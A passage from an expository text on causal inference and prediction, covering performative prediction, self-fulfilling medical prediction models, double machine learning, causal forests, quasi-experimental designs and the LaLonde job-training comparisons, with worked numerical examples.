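Other economists replied that the size of the shift has to be measured. Behaviour can change with policy, as Lucas showed, but if it changes only a little, the old model will still be roughly right. The figure of 4.5 comes from a simple model with assumed values, so the real shift could be larger or smaller. Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts explained the rise of both inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, and tried to test whether behaviour had changed when policy did.

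Lucas accepted that people usually adapt slowly, and that the problem only occasionally matters for short-term forecasts. But some policies change behaviour at once. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, people start to spend a larger share of their after-tax income, so a model fitted to earlier data will be wrong from the start.

Policy-invariant parameters have also been hard to find. After Lucas, many economists tried to estimate parameters describing people's preferences and firms' technology, which they hoped would not depend on policy. Heckman judged in 1999 that the results were mixed at best, and that economic data had not yielded many stable parameters. The claim that a parameter is structural is therefore a hypothesis, which can be wrong even if the model fits past data well.

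### Performative prediction

When people act on a prediction, they can change the outcome it was meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions with this effect performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. In Pearl's terms, D(θ) is the distribution that results from an intervention setting the model to θ. The framework assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so it doesn't cover cases where people take years to learn how to respond.

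If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its average error once people are using it is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues call this the performative risk, and use it to distinguish two properties of a model:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data that arise while this one is in use.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each candidate judged on the data that its own use would produce.

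They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose there are equal numbers of red and blue coins. With a forecast of 50%, a red coin lands heads 70% of the time and a blue one 30%. Raising or lowering the forecast moves the chance of heads in the same direction, by a fifth as much. If a model forecasts 70% for red coins, 74% of them land heads. A model retrained on the new data forecasts 74%, and 74.8% land heads. Further retraining leads to a forecast of 75%, at which 75% land heads. A model that forecasts 75% for red coins and 25% for blue ones is therefore stable.

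The optimal model forecasts about an 83% chance of heads for red coins, but only about 77% of them then land heads. Its mean squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because the exaggerated forecasts push the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. If heads meant that a borrower defaulted, the optimal model would have lower error partly because it caused more of the risky borrowers to default.

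Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app forecasts a jam, forecasting a 100% chance of a jam keeps the road clear. The retrained model then forecasts 0%, the road fills up, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is the least curvature of the error function, and β limits how sharply that function's slope can change. If this inequality fails, or if the error function has no positive γ or finite β, retraining may never settle.

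When predictions have only a weak effect on the data, every stable model is provably close to every optimal one, for suitable error functions. When the effect is stronger, stable and optimal models can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example that satisfies the convergence condition, but where retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of social events were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a forecast could make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence outcomes and still match them on average. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that an algorithm can always find such forecasts efficiently, even if outcomes respond to them in abrupt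 jumps. The result assumes that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts don't change people's recorded characteristics.

Perdomo also shows that these forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose an event is always one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it will be right on average and will pass any test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. The mean squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always said 0% would have an error of 0.01, since the event would happen just 1% of the time.

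Even the performatively optimal model is usually optimal only as a predictor. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the distribution they produce. Perdomo notes that the same framework can instead score a model by how good the outcomes are for people. But finding the best model by that standard requires knowing how outcomes would change under models nobody has used yet, which is a causal question.

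### A model that harms patients while its accuracy improves

A medical prediction model can do harm and appear more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in 2025) gives the example of a hospital that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only the patients it expects to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

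Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive for six months with treatment and 30% without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 80% survive with treatment and 70% without it. The model learned from records in which everyone had treatment, so it predicts 50% for the first group and 80% for the second. Both predictions are correct under the old policy of treating everyone.

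A common measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, which statisticians call discrimination.

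Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. Under the old policy, 50 patients with fast-growing tumours survive and 50 die, while 80 with slow-growing tumours survive and 20 die. That makes 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The model ranks the survivor higher in 80 × 50 = 4,000 pairs and ties in 4,100. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (4,000 + 2,050)/9,100, or about 0.66. Under the new policy, the same calculation gives 7,450/9,900, or about 0.75.

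| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Overall survival | AUC of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 50% | 80% | 65% | 0.66 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours (the new policy) | 30% | 80% | 55% | 0.75 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 70% | 60% | 0.60 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months under the new policy, and the AUC rises because their deaths widen the gap between the groups. If the hospital had to stop treating half of its patients, it should have chosen those with slow-growing tumours, who lose less by going untreated. The AUC would then have fallen, so a hospital that chose among these three policies by AUC would pick the one with the most deaths.

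Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions. They assume two groups of patients, a treatment that people either get or don't, and an old policy of treating everyone or no one. The new policy treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above some threshold. They also assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that neither outcome is certain in either group. If the treatment doesn't make the outcome less likely in either group, the AUC can't fall when the hospital starts to use the model. They call a model self-fulfilling when its AUC doesn't fall after it is put into use. When the outcome is survival and the hospital used to treat everyone, the new policy is also harmful if the group that loses the treatment was benefiting from it. This doesn't depend on how accurate the model was originally.

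Conversely, a model can become less accurate because doctors successfully treat the patients it identifies as high-risk. Suppose a model correctly predicts that, without treatment, 40% of one group and 10% of another equally large group will have heart attacks. Doctors then give the first group a drug that halves their risk. The overall heart attack rate falls from 25% to 15%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to about 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its lower AUC, and doctors stopped giving the drug as a result, the heart attack rate would return to 25%.

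Under these assumptions, three facts are enough to tell whether a model that changed outcomes did harm: whether the outcome is good or bad, whether everyone or no one had the treatment before, and whether the AUC rose or fell. The change in the AUC alone is not enough. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran numerical experiments over ranges of values they considered reasonable and found harmful self-fulfilling models even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

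### Calibration before and after deployment

In the cancer example, the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% now survive. This change shows up in calibration (how well predicted chances match the shares of people who have the outcome) but not in the AUC.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on data from before deployment is also calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment stayed the same or had no effect. If the same prediction is correct for a group before and after deployment, the group's average outcome has not changed. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions, although hospitals would normally take stable calibration as a sign that the model was working well.

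The proof relies on the two groups having different predictions. With more than two groups, some patients with a 50% prediction could gain from the new policy while others with the same prediction lose as much, and the model would still be calibrated. Poor calibration after deployment also doesn't show whether the change was good or bad. In the heart attack example, the model predicts 40% for a group in which only 20% now have a heart attack, because the drug works.

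In the cancer example, retraining the model on recent data, the usual remedy for poor calibration, would make the harm harder to see. The retrained model would correctly predict survival rates of 30% and 80%, and the hospital would keep treating the same patients if its threshold lay anywhere between them. The model would be performatively stable, with an AUC of 0.75 and perfect calibration, while overall survival stayed at 55%. The new records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so nobody could learn from them that treatment would raise those patients' survival to 50%.

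Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. A comparison of outcomes before and after deployment can still mislead if other policies changed at the same time or outcomes were already improving. They think the best test is a trial that randomly assigns doctors or care teams to work with or without the model, then compares their patients' outcomes.

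## What added assumptions buy, and how causal machine learning uses them

Randomised trials are often unethical, too slow or too expensive. Without one, a hospital or school that has only its records must add assumptions to identify an intervention's effect, and machine learning can then help estimate it. According to Athey, machine learning adds little to identification but greatly improves estimation when there are many recorded characteristics and nobody knows the shape of the relationships between them.

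### The adjustment formula

Let D be the treatment (1 for a tutored pupil, 0 for an untutored one) and X the characteristics in the records. The most common approach relies on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same X, who gets the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0).
- Overlap: at every value of X, the chance of treatment is above 0 and below 1.
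- Consistency: the outcome in the records is Y(1) for a treated person and Y(0) for an untreated one. This requires that everyone who gets the treatment gets the same thing, and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

The mean outcome if everyone had the treatment then follows in three steps:

E[Y(1)] = Σ E[Y(1) | X = x] P(x)

= Σ E[Y(1) | D = 1, X = x] P(x)

= Σ E[Y | D = 1, X = x] P(x), with each sum running over the values of x.

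The top line divides the population into groups with the same characteristics and weights each group by its size. The middle line uses unconfoundedness: within a group, treated people have the same average Y(1) as everyone else. The bottom line uses consistency to replace Y(1), which we can't see for everyone, with the recorded outcomes of treated people. Overlap ensures that every group contains some treated people. The same steps work for Y(0), and subtracting gives the adjustment formula:

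average treatment effect = Σ (E[Y | D = 1, X = x] − E[Y | D = 0, X = x]) P(x).

Suppose the school in the tutoring example had tested its pupils' preparation before the year began. Among weak pupils, 240 of the 400 with tutors passed (60%), compared with 40 of the 100 without (40%), a difference of 20 points. Among strong pupils, 90% passed with tutors and 80% without, a difference of 10 points. Half the pupils are weak, so the formula gives an average effect of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 points, which is correct. The raw comparison gave −6 points because a larger share of the tutored pupils were weak. The formula corrects for this by giving the tutored and untutored groups the same mix of weak and strong pupils as the whole school.

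Weighting pupils using the propensity score, the chance of treatment given X, gives the same answer. A strong pupil had a 20% chance of getting a tutor, so each strong pupil with a tutor stands for five strong pupils. Each weak pupil with a tutor stands for 1.25 weak pupils. The weighted tutored passes add up to 90 × 5 + 240 × 1.25 = 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. The weighted untutored passes add up to 600, or 60%.

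### Which of the assumptions data can check

No test on observational data can verify unconfoundedness. Suppose teachers also gave tutors to pupils whose parents asked for one, and those parents helped more with homework. Even within the weak group, tutored pupils would then get more help at home than untutored pupils, but the records would look the same as if tutoring had a larger effect.

Researchers can partly check overlap with data. Tjandra and colleagues suggest training a model to predict who gets the treatment. If it predicts very well, many people had almost no chance of being in the other group. If it predicts no better than guessing, treatment may have been close to random, or the model may be poor. They also advise asking the people who assign the treatment, who may know of patients who would never get it. Overlap can conflict with unconfoundedness. Adding characteristics can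 make it more believable that nothing important is missing, but makes it harder to find treated and untreated people who match on all of them.

Consistency depends mostly on knowing what the treatment is. If "tutoring" covers both an hour a day with a trained teacher and ten minutes a week with a volunteer, the estimate describes a mixture that schools may never offer again. A separate problem is that one person's treatment can affect another person's outcome. For example, treating one patient's infection can protect other patients in the same ward.

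### Why a good predictor can still estimate the effect badly

Even when all three assumptions hold and the records include every confounder, a predictor trained for accuracy can get the effect badly wrong. Suppose D is now an amount of tutoring, X is parents' income, and Y is an exam score. D and X each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because richer parents buy more tutoring. The true relationship is

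Y = 0.1D + 0.2X + noise, with noise of variance 1.

A model with both tutoring (D) and income has a mean squared error of 1 and gives the correct effect of tutoring, 0.10. If the model leaves out income, tutoring acts as a proxy for it, and the coefficient on D nearly triples, to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28. But the mean squared error rises by less than 1%, to 1 + 0.2² × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.0076.

In a small dataset, leaving out income would even improve the predictions. Estimating one more coefficient from N cases adds about 1/N to the expected squared error here, which is more than 0.0076 when N is below about 130. Athey and Imbens (2019) make the same general point in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, that a model can predict better without a variable whose true coefficient is close to zero but not exactly zero.

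Machine learning methods make many such trades because they use regularisation, which penalises complicated models to stop them from fitting noise. The lasso, a form of regression, penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Analysts usually choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which measures predictive accuracy. In the example, a lasso could drop tutoring even sooner than income, because leaving out tutoring raises the error by only 0.19%, and the estimated effect would then be zero. An analyst can force the method to keep tutoring, but it may then drop income and give an estimate of 0.28. Tjandra and colleagues warn that regularisation can lead researchers to conclude too early that a treatment has little or no effect, and can hide differences in effect between patients.

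Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, call this problem regularisation bias. It can persist in large datasets, because a penalised model's errors usually shrink more slowly than the sampling error of an average. The bias then becomes large relative to the reported uncertainty, and confidence intervals miss the true effect. In one simulation, they used a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to estimate the influence of the confounders. The effect estimates were far too high, even though the true function was smooth and depended on only a few variables, which should have made the task fairly easy.

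### Double machine learning

Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues developed, reduces this bias by predicting the treatment as well as the outcome. Its simplest version assumes

Y = θD + g(X) + U and D = m(X) + V.

Here θ is the effect of one unit of treatment, which is the same for everyone, g and m can be complicated unknown functions, and U and V are the parts that X doesn't explain. The procedure has five steps:

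1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
2. In one half, train a model to predict Y from X, without using D, and another to predict D from X.
3. In the other half, subtract these predictions from the actual values of Y and D. The differences are called residuals.
4. Fit a line to the outcome residuals as a function of the treatment residuals. Its slope is the estimate of θ.
5. Swap the halves, repeat the process, and average the two estimates.

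Any machine learning method can make the predictions. In the exam example, the best predictions from income are 0.9X for tutoring and 0.29X for the score. The treatment residual is V, the part of tutoring that income doesn't explain. The outcome residual is 0.1V plus noise, so regressing it on V gives a slope of 0.10, the true effect of tutoring.

Suppose regularisation makes both predictions 10% too small, so that they are 0.81X and 0.261X. Each residual then still depends partly on income, and the slope becomes 0.109. An analyst who uses only an outcome model might also estimate income's influence on the score as 10% too small, at 0.18 instead of 0.2. Subtracting 0.18X from the scores and regressing the remainder on tutoring gives a slope of 0.118.

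| Shrinkage of the predictions | Estimate using only an outcome model | Double machine learning estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 1% | 0.1018 | 0.1001 |
| 10% | 0.1180 | 0.1091 |

When the shrinkage falls from 10% to 1%, the error of the outcome-only estimate becomes 10 times smaller, but the error of double machine learning becomes almost 100 times smaller. If the coefficients for predicting the score and tutoring are too small by a and c, the error in the slope is

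(ac − θc²) / (0.19 + c²),

where 0.19 is the variance of V. Every term in the numerator is a product of two mistakes. Income left in the outcome residuals does no harm unless some is also left in the treatment residuals. This property, called Neyman orthogonality, means that small mistakes in the predictions have almost no effect on the estimate.

Swapping the halves, called cross-fitting, guards against overfitting. Suppose the outcome model were trained on the same pupils whose outcomes it predicts, and its predictions included a fifth of each pupil's deviation from the average for that income. The outcome residuals would be a fifth too small, and the estimate would be 0.08 instead of 0.10. A model trained on other pupils can't fit these deviations. Because each half is used in both roles, every pupil contributes to the final estimate.

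Another version allows effects to vary from person to person and estimates their average. For a treatment that people either get or don't, it averages this quantity over all cases:

g(1, X) − g(0, X) + D(Y − g(1, X))/m(X) − (1 − D)(Y − g(0, X))/(1 − m(X)).

Here g(1, X) and g(0, X) are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and m(X) is the predicted chance of treatment. The first two terms are the outcome model's estimate of the effect. The other two correct that estimate using the model's prediction errors, with more weight on people who were unlikely to get the treatment they got.

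In the school, suppose the outcome model ignores preparedness and predicts 66% for all tutored pupils and 72% for all untutored ones. On its own, this model would give an effect of −6 points. But if the treatment model correctly gives the chances of being tutored as 80% and 20%, then on weighted average, tutored pupils did 9 points better than predicted and untutored pupils 12 points worse. The estimate becomes −6 + 9 + 12 = 15 points.

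| Outcome model | Treatment model | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uses preparedness | Uses preparedness | +15 |
| Ignores preparedness | Uses preparedness | +15 |
| Uses preparedness | Ignores preparedness | +15 |
| Ignores preparedness | Ignores preparedness | −6 |

### What the theorems on double machine learning guarantee

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a theorem for each version. Both assume independent cases, cross-fitting, and outcomes without too many extreme values. The other conditions are:

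- For a constant effect θ, the two equations must hold, and the treatment must still vary after accounting for X. The treatment model's error, multiplied by the sum of both models' errors, must shrink faster than 1/√N.
- For the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment, both the true and the predicted chances of treatment must stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. The product of the treatment model's error and the outcome model's error must shrink faster than 1/√N.

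Under these conditions, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and approximately follows a bell curve. In large samples, 95% confidence intervals contain the target about 95% of the time. For the average effect, the estimate also has the smallest variance that theory allows.

The conditions on the errors hold if each error shrinks faster than one over the fourth root of N. With 10,000 cases, one over the fourth root is 0.1, while one over the square root, the benchmark for the effect estimate, is 0.01. The models can therefore be much less accurate than the effect estimate needs to be. In a randomised trial, where researchers know the chance of treatment exactly, the outcome model's error in the average-effect version can shrink at any rate, as long as it approaches zero as N grows.

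"Error" here means the distance from the best possible prediction given X. An analyst can't measure this directly, because held-out error also includes noise that no model could predict. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, caution that off-the-shelf algorithms may not improve fast enough, and that it is often hard to tell whether they have. They reanalysed a study of how the pay for a task on an online job platform affects how quickly someone takes it, which used the text of job postings to account for differences between tasks. Reasonable choices of algorithm gave substantially different estimates and could change the economic conclusion. The random split also affects results in smaller datasets, so Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with different splits and reporting the median.

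Neither theorem shows that the target is a causal effect. The average-effect theorem is about the right-hand side of the adjustment formula, which equals the average treatment effect only if X accounts for all the confounding. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that without unconfoundedness the theorem still holds, but the quantity being estimated is an association. If the school had no record of preparedness, it would get a valid confidence interval for the −6 difference.

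### Causal forests

An analyst can use a causal forest to find out who benefits most. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) introduced this method, which adapts random forests to estimate conditional average treatment effects.

A decision tree divides people into two groups by one characteristic, such as attendance above or below 90%, and then keeps dividing the groups. A predictive tree chooses splits that make outcomes similar within each group. A causal tree chooses splits that make the estimated effects in the two groups as different as possible. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, a common rule is to maximise

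n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)² × (estimated effect in group 1 − estimated effect in group 2)².

In the school, splitting pupils by preparedness gives a score of ½ × ½ × (20 − 10)² = 25. Splitting them by month of birth would give a score of about 0 if birth month is unrelated to preparedness and to how much tutoring helps. When the tree stops splitting, the estimated effect in each final group, or leaf, is the mean outcome of its treated members minus the mean outcome of its untreated members. The forest averages the estimates of many trees, each grown on a random subsample of the cases.

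This splitting rule can overlook a confounder. If tutoring raised every pupil's chance of passing by 15 points, a split by preparedness would score 0, and the tree might leave weak and strong pupils in the same leaf. Wager and Athey therefore also describe trees that split people by how likely they are to get the treatment. Later versions of the method usually subtract predictions of the outcome and the treatment from the actual values, as double machine learning does, before growing the forest.

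Another problem is that a tree tries many splits and keeps those where effects appear to differ most, and part of that difference is due to chance. Estimating the effects from the same cases then makes large effects look too large and small ones too small. Honest estimation avoids this by using half of each subsample to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects.

Honesty leaves the tree with fewer cases in which to find real differences. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared forests with and without honesty on 7,500 benchmark datasets. When effects varied a lot and there were enough data to detect this, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to be as accurate as forests without honesty. Hou and Fernández-Loría regard honesty as a form of regularisation and argue that analysts should choose it case by case, although widely used software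 applies it by default.

Wager and Athey's main theorem on causal forests concerns the estimate at a single value of x chosen in advance. It states that this estimate converges to the true effect and approximately follows a bell curve centred on it, with a variance that the analyst can estimate. The conditions are:

- Unconfoundedness and overlap hold, and the cases are independent.
- The characteristics are spread over their whole range, with no gaps, and average outcomes change smoothly with them.
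- The trees are honest, and every characteristic always has some minimum chance of being the next one to split on.
- Every split leaves at least a fixed share of the cases on each side.
- The subsamples grow more slowly than the dataset, but not too slowly.

The last condition is restrictive. With ten characteristics, the theorem requires subsamples that grow faster than about N^0.986, even with the most favourable settings it allows. When subsamples are nearly as large as the dataset, averaging over trees reduces the variance only slowly, so the estimates may improve very slowly as data accumulate.

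Wager and Athey also tested the confidence intervals on simulated data with 500 cases, where the true effect was zero for everyone. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time with 2 characteristics, but only 85% of the time with 30. The average squared error was about 0.02 in both cases, so comparing errors would not have shown that the intervals were less reliable with 30 characteristics.

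Standard ways of growing trees don't satisfy the condition on splits. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, studied single causal trees in a very favourable setting, with random treatment and the same effect for everyone. Because there are no real differences to find, a tree splits on noise, and it often cuts off a very small group at the edge of the data. The estimate for that group depends on only a few people. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that the largest error anywhere can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, and that honesty does not solve the problem. The average error can still be small because few people belong to the badly estimated groups, but a doctor who relies on the estimate for one of those patients could be seriously misled.

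Requiring a minimum number of cases in each leaf reduces this problem, but it can also obscure real differences in effect. Cattaneo and colleagues' proofs cover single trees, not forests, which average many trees. But they point out that existing guarantees for forests often assume balanced splits, and that nobody has shown how to calculate valid confidence intervals for forests grown in the standard way.

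### How flexible models can hide violated assumptions

In 2026, Tjandra and colleagues warned medical researchers that flexible models make it easier to miss a violated assumption, because they use any variable that improves their predictions, whatever the reason. For example, a hospital room number can predict infection because patients catch infections from the room's previous occupants. An analyst might conclude that a treatment works better for patients in certain rooms, when in fact one patient's treatment is affecting another's outcome.

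The strength of a dose belongs in the definition of the treatment, but an analyst who gives the model every available variable may adjust for it as if it were a confounder. This can remove some or all of the treatment's effect from the estimate. Adjusting for something the treatment changes, such as birthweight in the smoking example, causes a similar problem.

A model can also hide a lack of overlap. Suppose teachers had given a tutor to every weak pupil. An analyst applying the adjustment formula by hand would look for untutored weak pupils and find none. But a model trained on untutored pupils, who would all be strong, might predict that a weak pupil without a tutor has an 80% chance of passing. Since 60% of weak pupils pass with a tutor, the estimated effect for them would be −20 points instead of +20, and nothing in the output would show that the 80% was extrapolated from strong pupils.

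Tjandra and colleagues recommend working with experts in the field to draw a diagram of the causes before choosing a model, and adjusting only for variables measured before treatment. These precautions help with the mistakes above, but they can't supply data on a confounder that nobody recorded.

### Designs that replace unconfoundedness

When an important confounder was not measured, an analyst can sometimes still estimate a treatment's effect by using a feature of how people came to be treated. Three common designs do this, each with its own assumptions.

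An instrumental variable influences who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a lottery offers free tutoring, and 70% of winners get a tutor, while 30% of losers get one another way. If 70% of winners and 64% of losers pass, winning raised the tutoring rate by 40 percentage points and the pass rate by 6. The estimated effect of tutoring on the pass rate is 6/0.4 = 15 points. This assumes that winning affects results only through tutoring, and that it doesn't discourage anyone from having a tutor. The estimate applies only to compliers, the pupils who get a tutor if they win but not if they lose.

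Athey's example is a firm that wants to know how its price affects sales. Changes in the cost of its materials can serve as an instrument if they affect the price but are unrelated to demand. The analysis then uses only the variation in price that these cost changes explain.

Chernozhukov and colleagues extend double machine learning to instruments that are as good as random only among people with the same X, and prove the same kind of result for the effect on compliers. The instrument must change how many people get the treatment, and at every value of X, people must have some chance of each value of the instrument. The error in predicting the instrument, multiplied by the sum of the errors in predicting the outcome and the treatment, must shrink faster than 1/√N. In one application, they use eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, as the instrument to estimate how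 taking part in the plan affects people's savings.

Regression discontinuity compares people just on either side of a cutoff. If every pupil who scores below 50 on an entrance test gets a tutor, pupils with 49 and 51 should be very similar apart from the tutoring. There is no overlap, because pupils with the same score are all treated alike. The design instead assumes that average results would not jump at 50 if tutoring did not differ there. This assumption would fail if teachers marked down their favourite pupils to get them a tutor. Even if it holds, the estimate applies only to pupils who score about 50.

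Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. Suppose a school's pass rate rises from 60% to 75% after it introduces tutoring, while the rate at a school without tutoring rises from 65% to 68%. The estimated effect in the tutored school is 15 − 3 = 12 points. The schools can differ from the start, but the design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without tutoring both rates would have changed by the same amount. Ahrens and colleagues use a version of this design to study the economic consequences of going into hospital. They assume parallel trends only among people with similar characteristics, and use double machine learning to adjust for those characteristics without assuming straight-line relationships.

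Data can cast doubt on these assumptions but can't prove them. For instance, if the two schools' pass rates had already been moving apart before the tutoring began, parallel trends would be hard to believe. But even if the trends had been similar until then, they might not have stayed similar without the tutoring.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. For unconfoundedness, the analyst usually calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. Suppose a hidden trait raises a pupil's chance of passing by the same amount with or without tutoring. The trait then biases the raw comparison by that amount multiplied by the difference between the shares of tutored and untutored pupils who have it.

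In the school without a record of preparedness, the raw difference is −6 points. A trait that raised the pass rate by 20 points and was 30 percentage points more common among untutored pupils would account for all of it, since 0.3 × 20 = 6. A stronger trait would mean that tutoring helps. Preparedness is much stronger, since it raises the pass rate by 35 points on average, and strong pupils make up 80% of the untutored group but only 20% of the tutored group. It therefore distorts the raw difference by 0.6 × 35 = 21 points, which is the gap between −6 and +15.

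This calculation can't show whether such a trait exists or how strong it is. Teachers could probably tell the school that preparedness differs a lot between the two groups, and that would be enough to distrust the −6. In other cases, an analyst can compare the required strength with the strength of the recorded confounders. The conclusion is more believable if only a much stronger confounder could reverse it, though the most important confounder may still be unmeasured.

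Tjandra and colleagues also suggest negative controls, in which the analyst runs the same procedure on a treatment that experts know has no effect on the outcome. If the procedure finds an effect, something is wrong with the data or the method. If it finds none, the result for the real treatment is somewhat more credible, but the real treatment may have confounders that the control does not. Even after all these checks, Tjandra and colleagues regard effects estimated from observational data as hypotheses that researchers can prioritise for randomised trials.

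## Observational estimates checked against randomised trials

When a randomised trial of a treatment exists, researchers can use it to check an observational estimate. They replace the trial's control group with untreated people from elsewhere, adjust for recorded differences between them and the treated people, and compare the resulting estimate with the trial's.

Suppose a school holds a lottery for tutors among its weak pupils, and 60% of the winners pass, compared with 40% of the losers. The effect is 20 points. An analyst who ignores the losers compares the winners with untutored pupils at another school. After adjusting for age and earlier marks, the analyst calculates that 55% of the winners would have passed without tutors, which gives an effect of 5 points. The winners' own results are the same in both calculations, so they cancel out of the error:

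(60 − 55) − (60 − 40) = 40 − 55 = −15 points.

Apart from chance differences, the losers show how the winners would have done without tutoring. The comparison can therefore test whether the adjusted comparison group is a good stand-in for the treated people, which observational data alone can't do. It tests the unconfoundedness assumption and the adjustment method together, so a failure doesn't show which was wrong. The quantity estimated is usually the average effect on the treated, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) among people who got the treatment.

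### A job training programme

*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It used data from the National Supported Work programme, which gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and then help finding a job. The women were on welfare, and the men were former drug addicts, former offenders or high-school dropouts. The programme's evaluators had randomly assigned people to training or to a control group. In the sample LaLonde used, training raised earnings in 1978 by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

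LaLonde then replaced the controls with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) shows that the men in these surveys had very different lives from the men in the programme.

| | Trained men | Trial controls | CPS men | PSID men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
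| Number | 297 | 425 | 15,922 | 2,490 |
| Mean age | 25 | 24 | 33 | 35 |
| High-school dropouts | 73% | 81% | 30% | 31% |
| Married | 17% | 16% | 71% | 87% |
| Mean earnings in 1975 | $3,070 | $3,030 | $13,650 | $19,060 |

LaLonde tried each of seven regression methods with the two full survey groups and four smaller groups chosen to resemble the trainees more closely. All seven gave about the same answer when used with the trial's own controls. With the survey groups, the estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, so an economist without the trial could easily have concluded that training lowered people's earnings. Tests of how well each regression fitted the data did little to identify the ones that matched the trial. Models that also described who joined the programme came somewhat closer to the trial's result but were imprecise.

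In 1999 the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used LaLonde's data on men but kept only those whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 trained men and 260 controls. The trial's estimate for this group was $1,794. Dehejia and Wahba calculated propensity scores, compared trained men with survey men who had similar scores, and discarded the survey men who resembled none of the trainees. Their estimates were close to the trial's, which they attributed to using only the comparable part of each survey.

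In papers from 2001 and 2005, Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd objected that Dehejia and Wahba's success did not extend to LaLonde's original sample of men. Imbens and Xu found the same when they applied modern methods to that sample. The estimates were similar to one another, but most were negative. Dehejia and Wahba's sample included only 62% of the original trained men. It also had an extra year of earnings data, and adjusting for this may have removed some confounding. But Imbens and Xu consider this sample, when combined with the CPS, an outlier in how well it reproduces the trial.

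### What overlap repaired

Imbens and Xu also reanalysed Dehejia and Wahba's sample with ten methods, including matching, weighting and double machine learning. Many trained men had no close counterpart in the surveys, and most survey men were nothing like the trainees. Imbens and Xu therefore dropped the trained men without counterparts and matched each of the rest to one survey man.

| | CPS comparison group | PSID comparison group |
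|---|---|---|
| Trial estimate before trimming | $1,794 | $1,794 |
| Raw difference between trained men and survey men | −$8,497 | −$15,204 |
| Adjusted estimates before trimming | All positive, of varying size | $4 to $2,420 |
| Trained men left after trimming | 164 | 80 |
| Trial estimate after trimming | $1,911 | $306 |
| Adjusted estimates after trimming | Around $1,911 | All negative |

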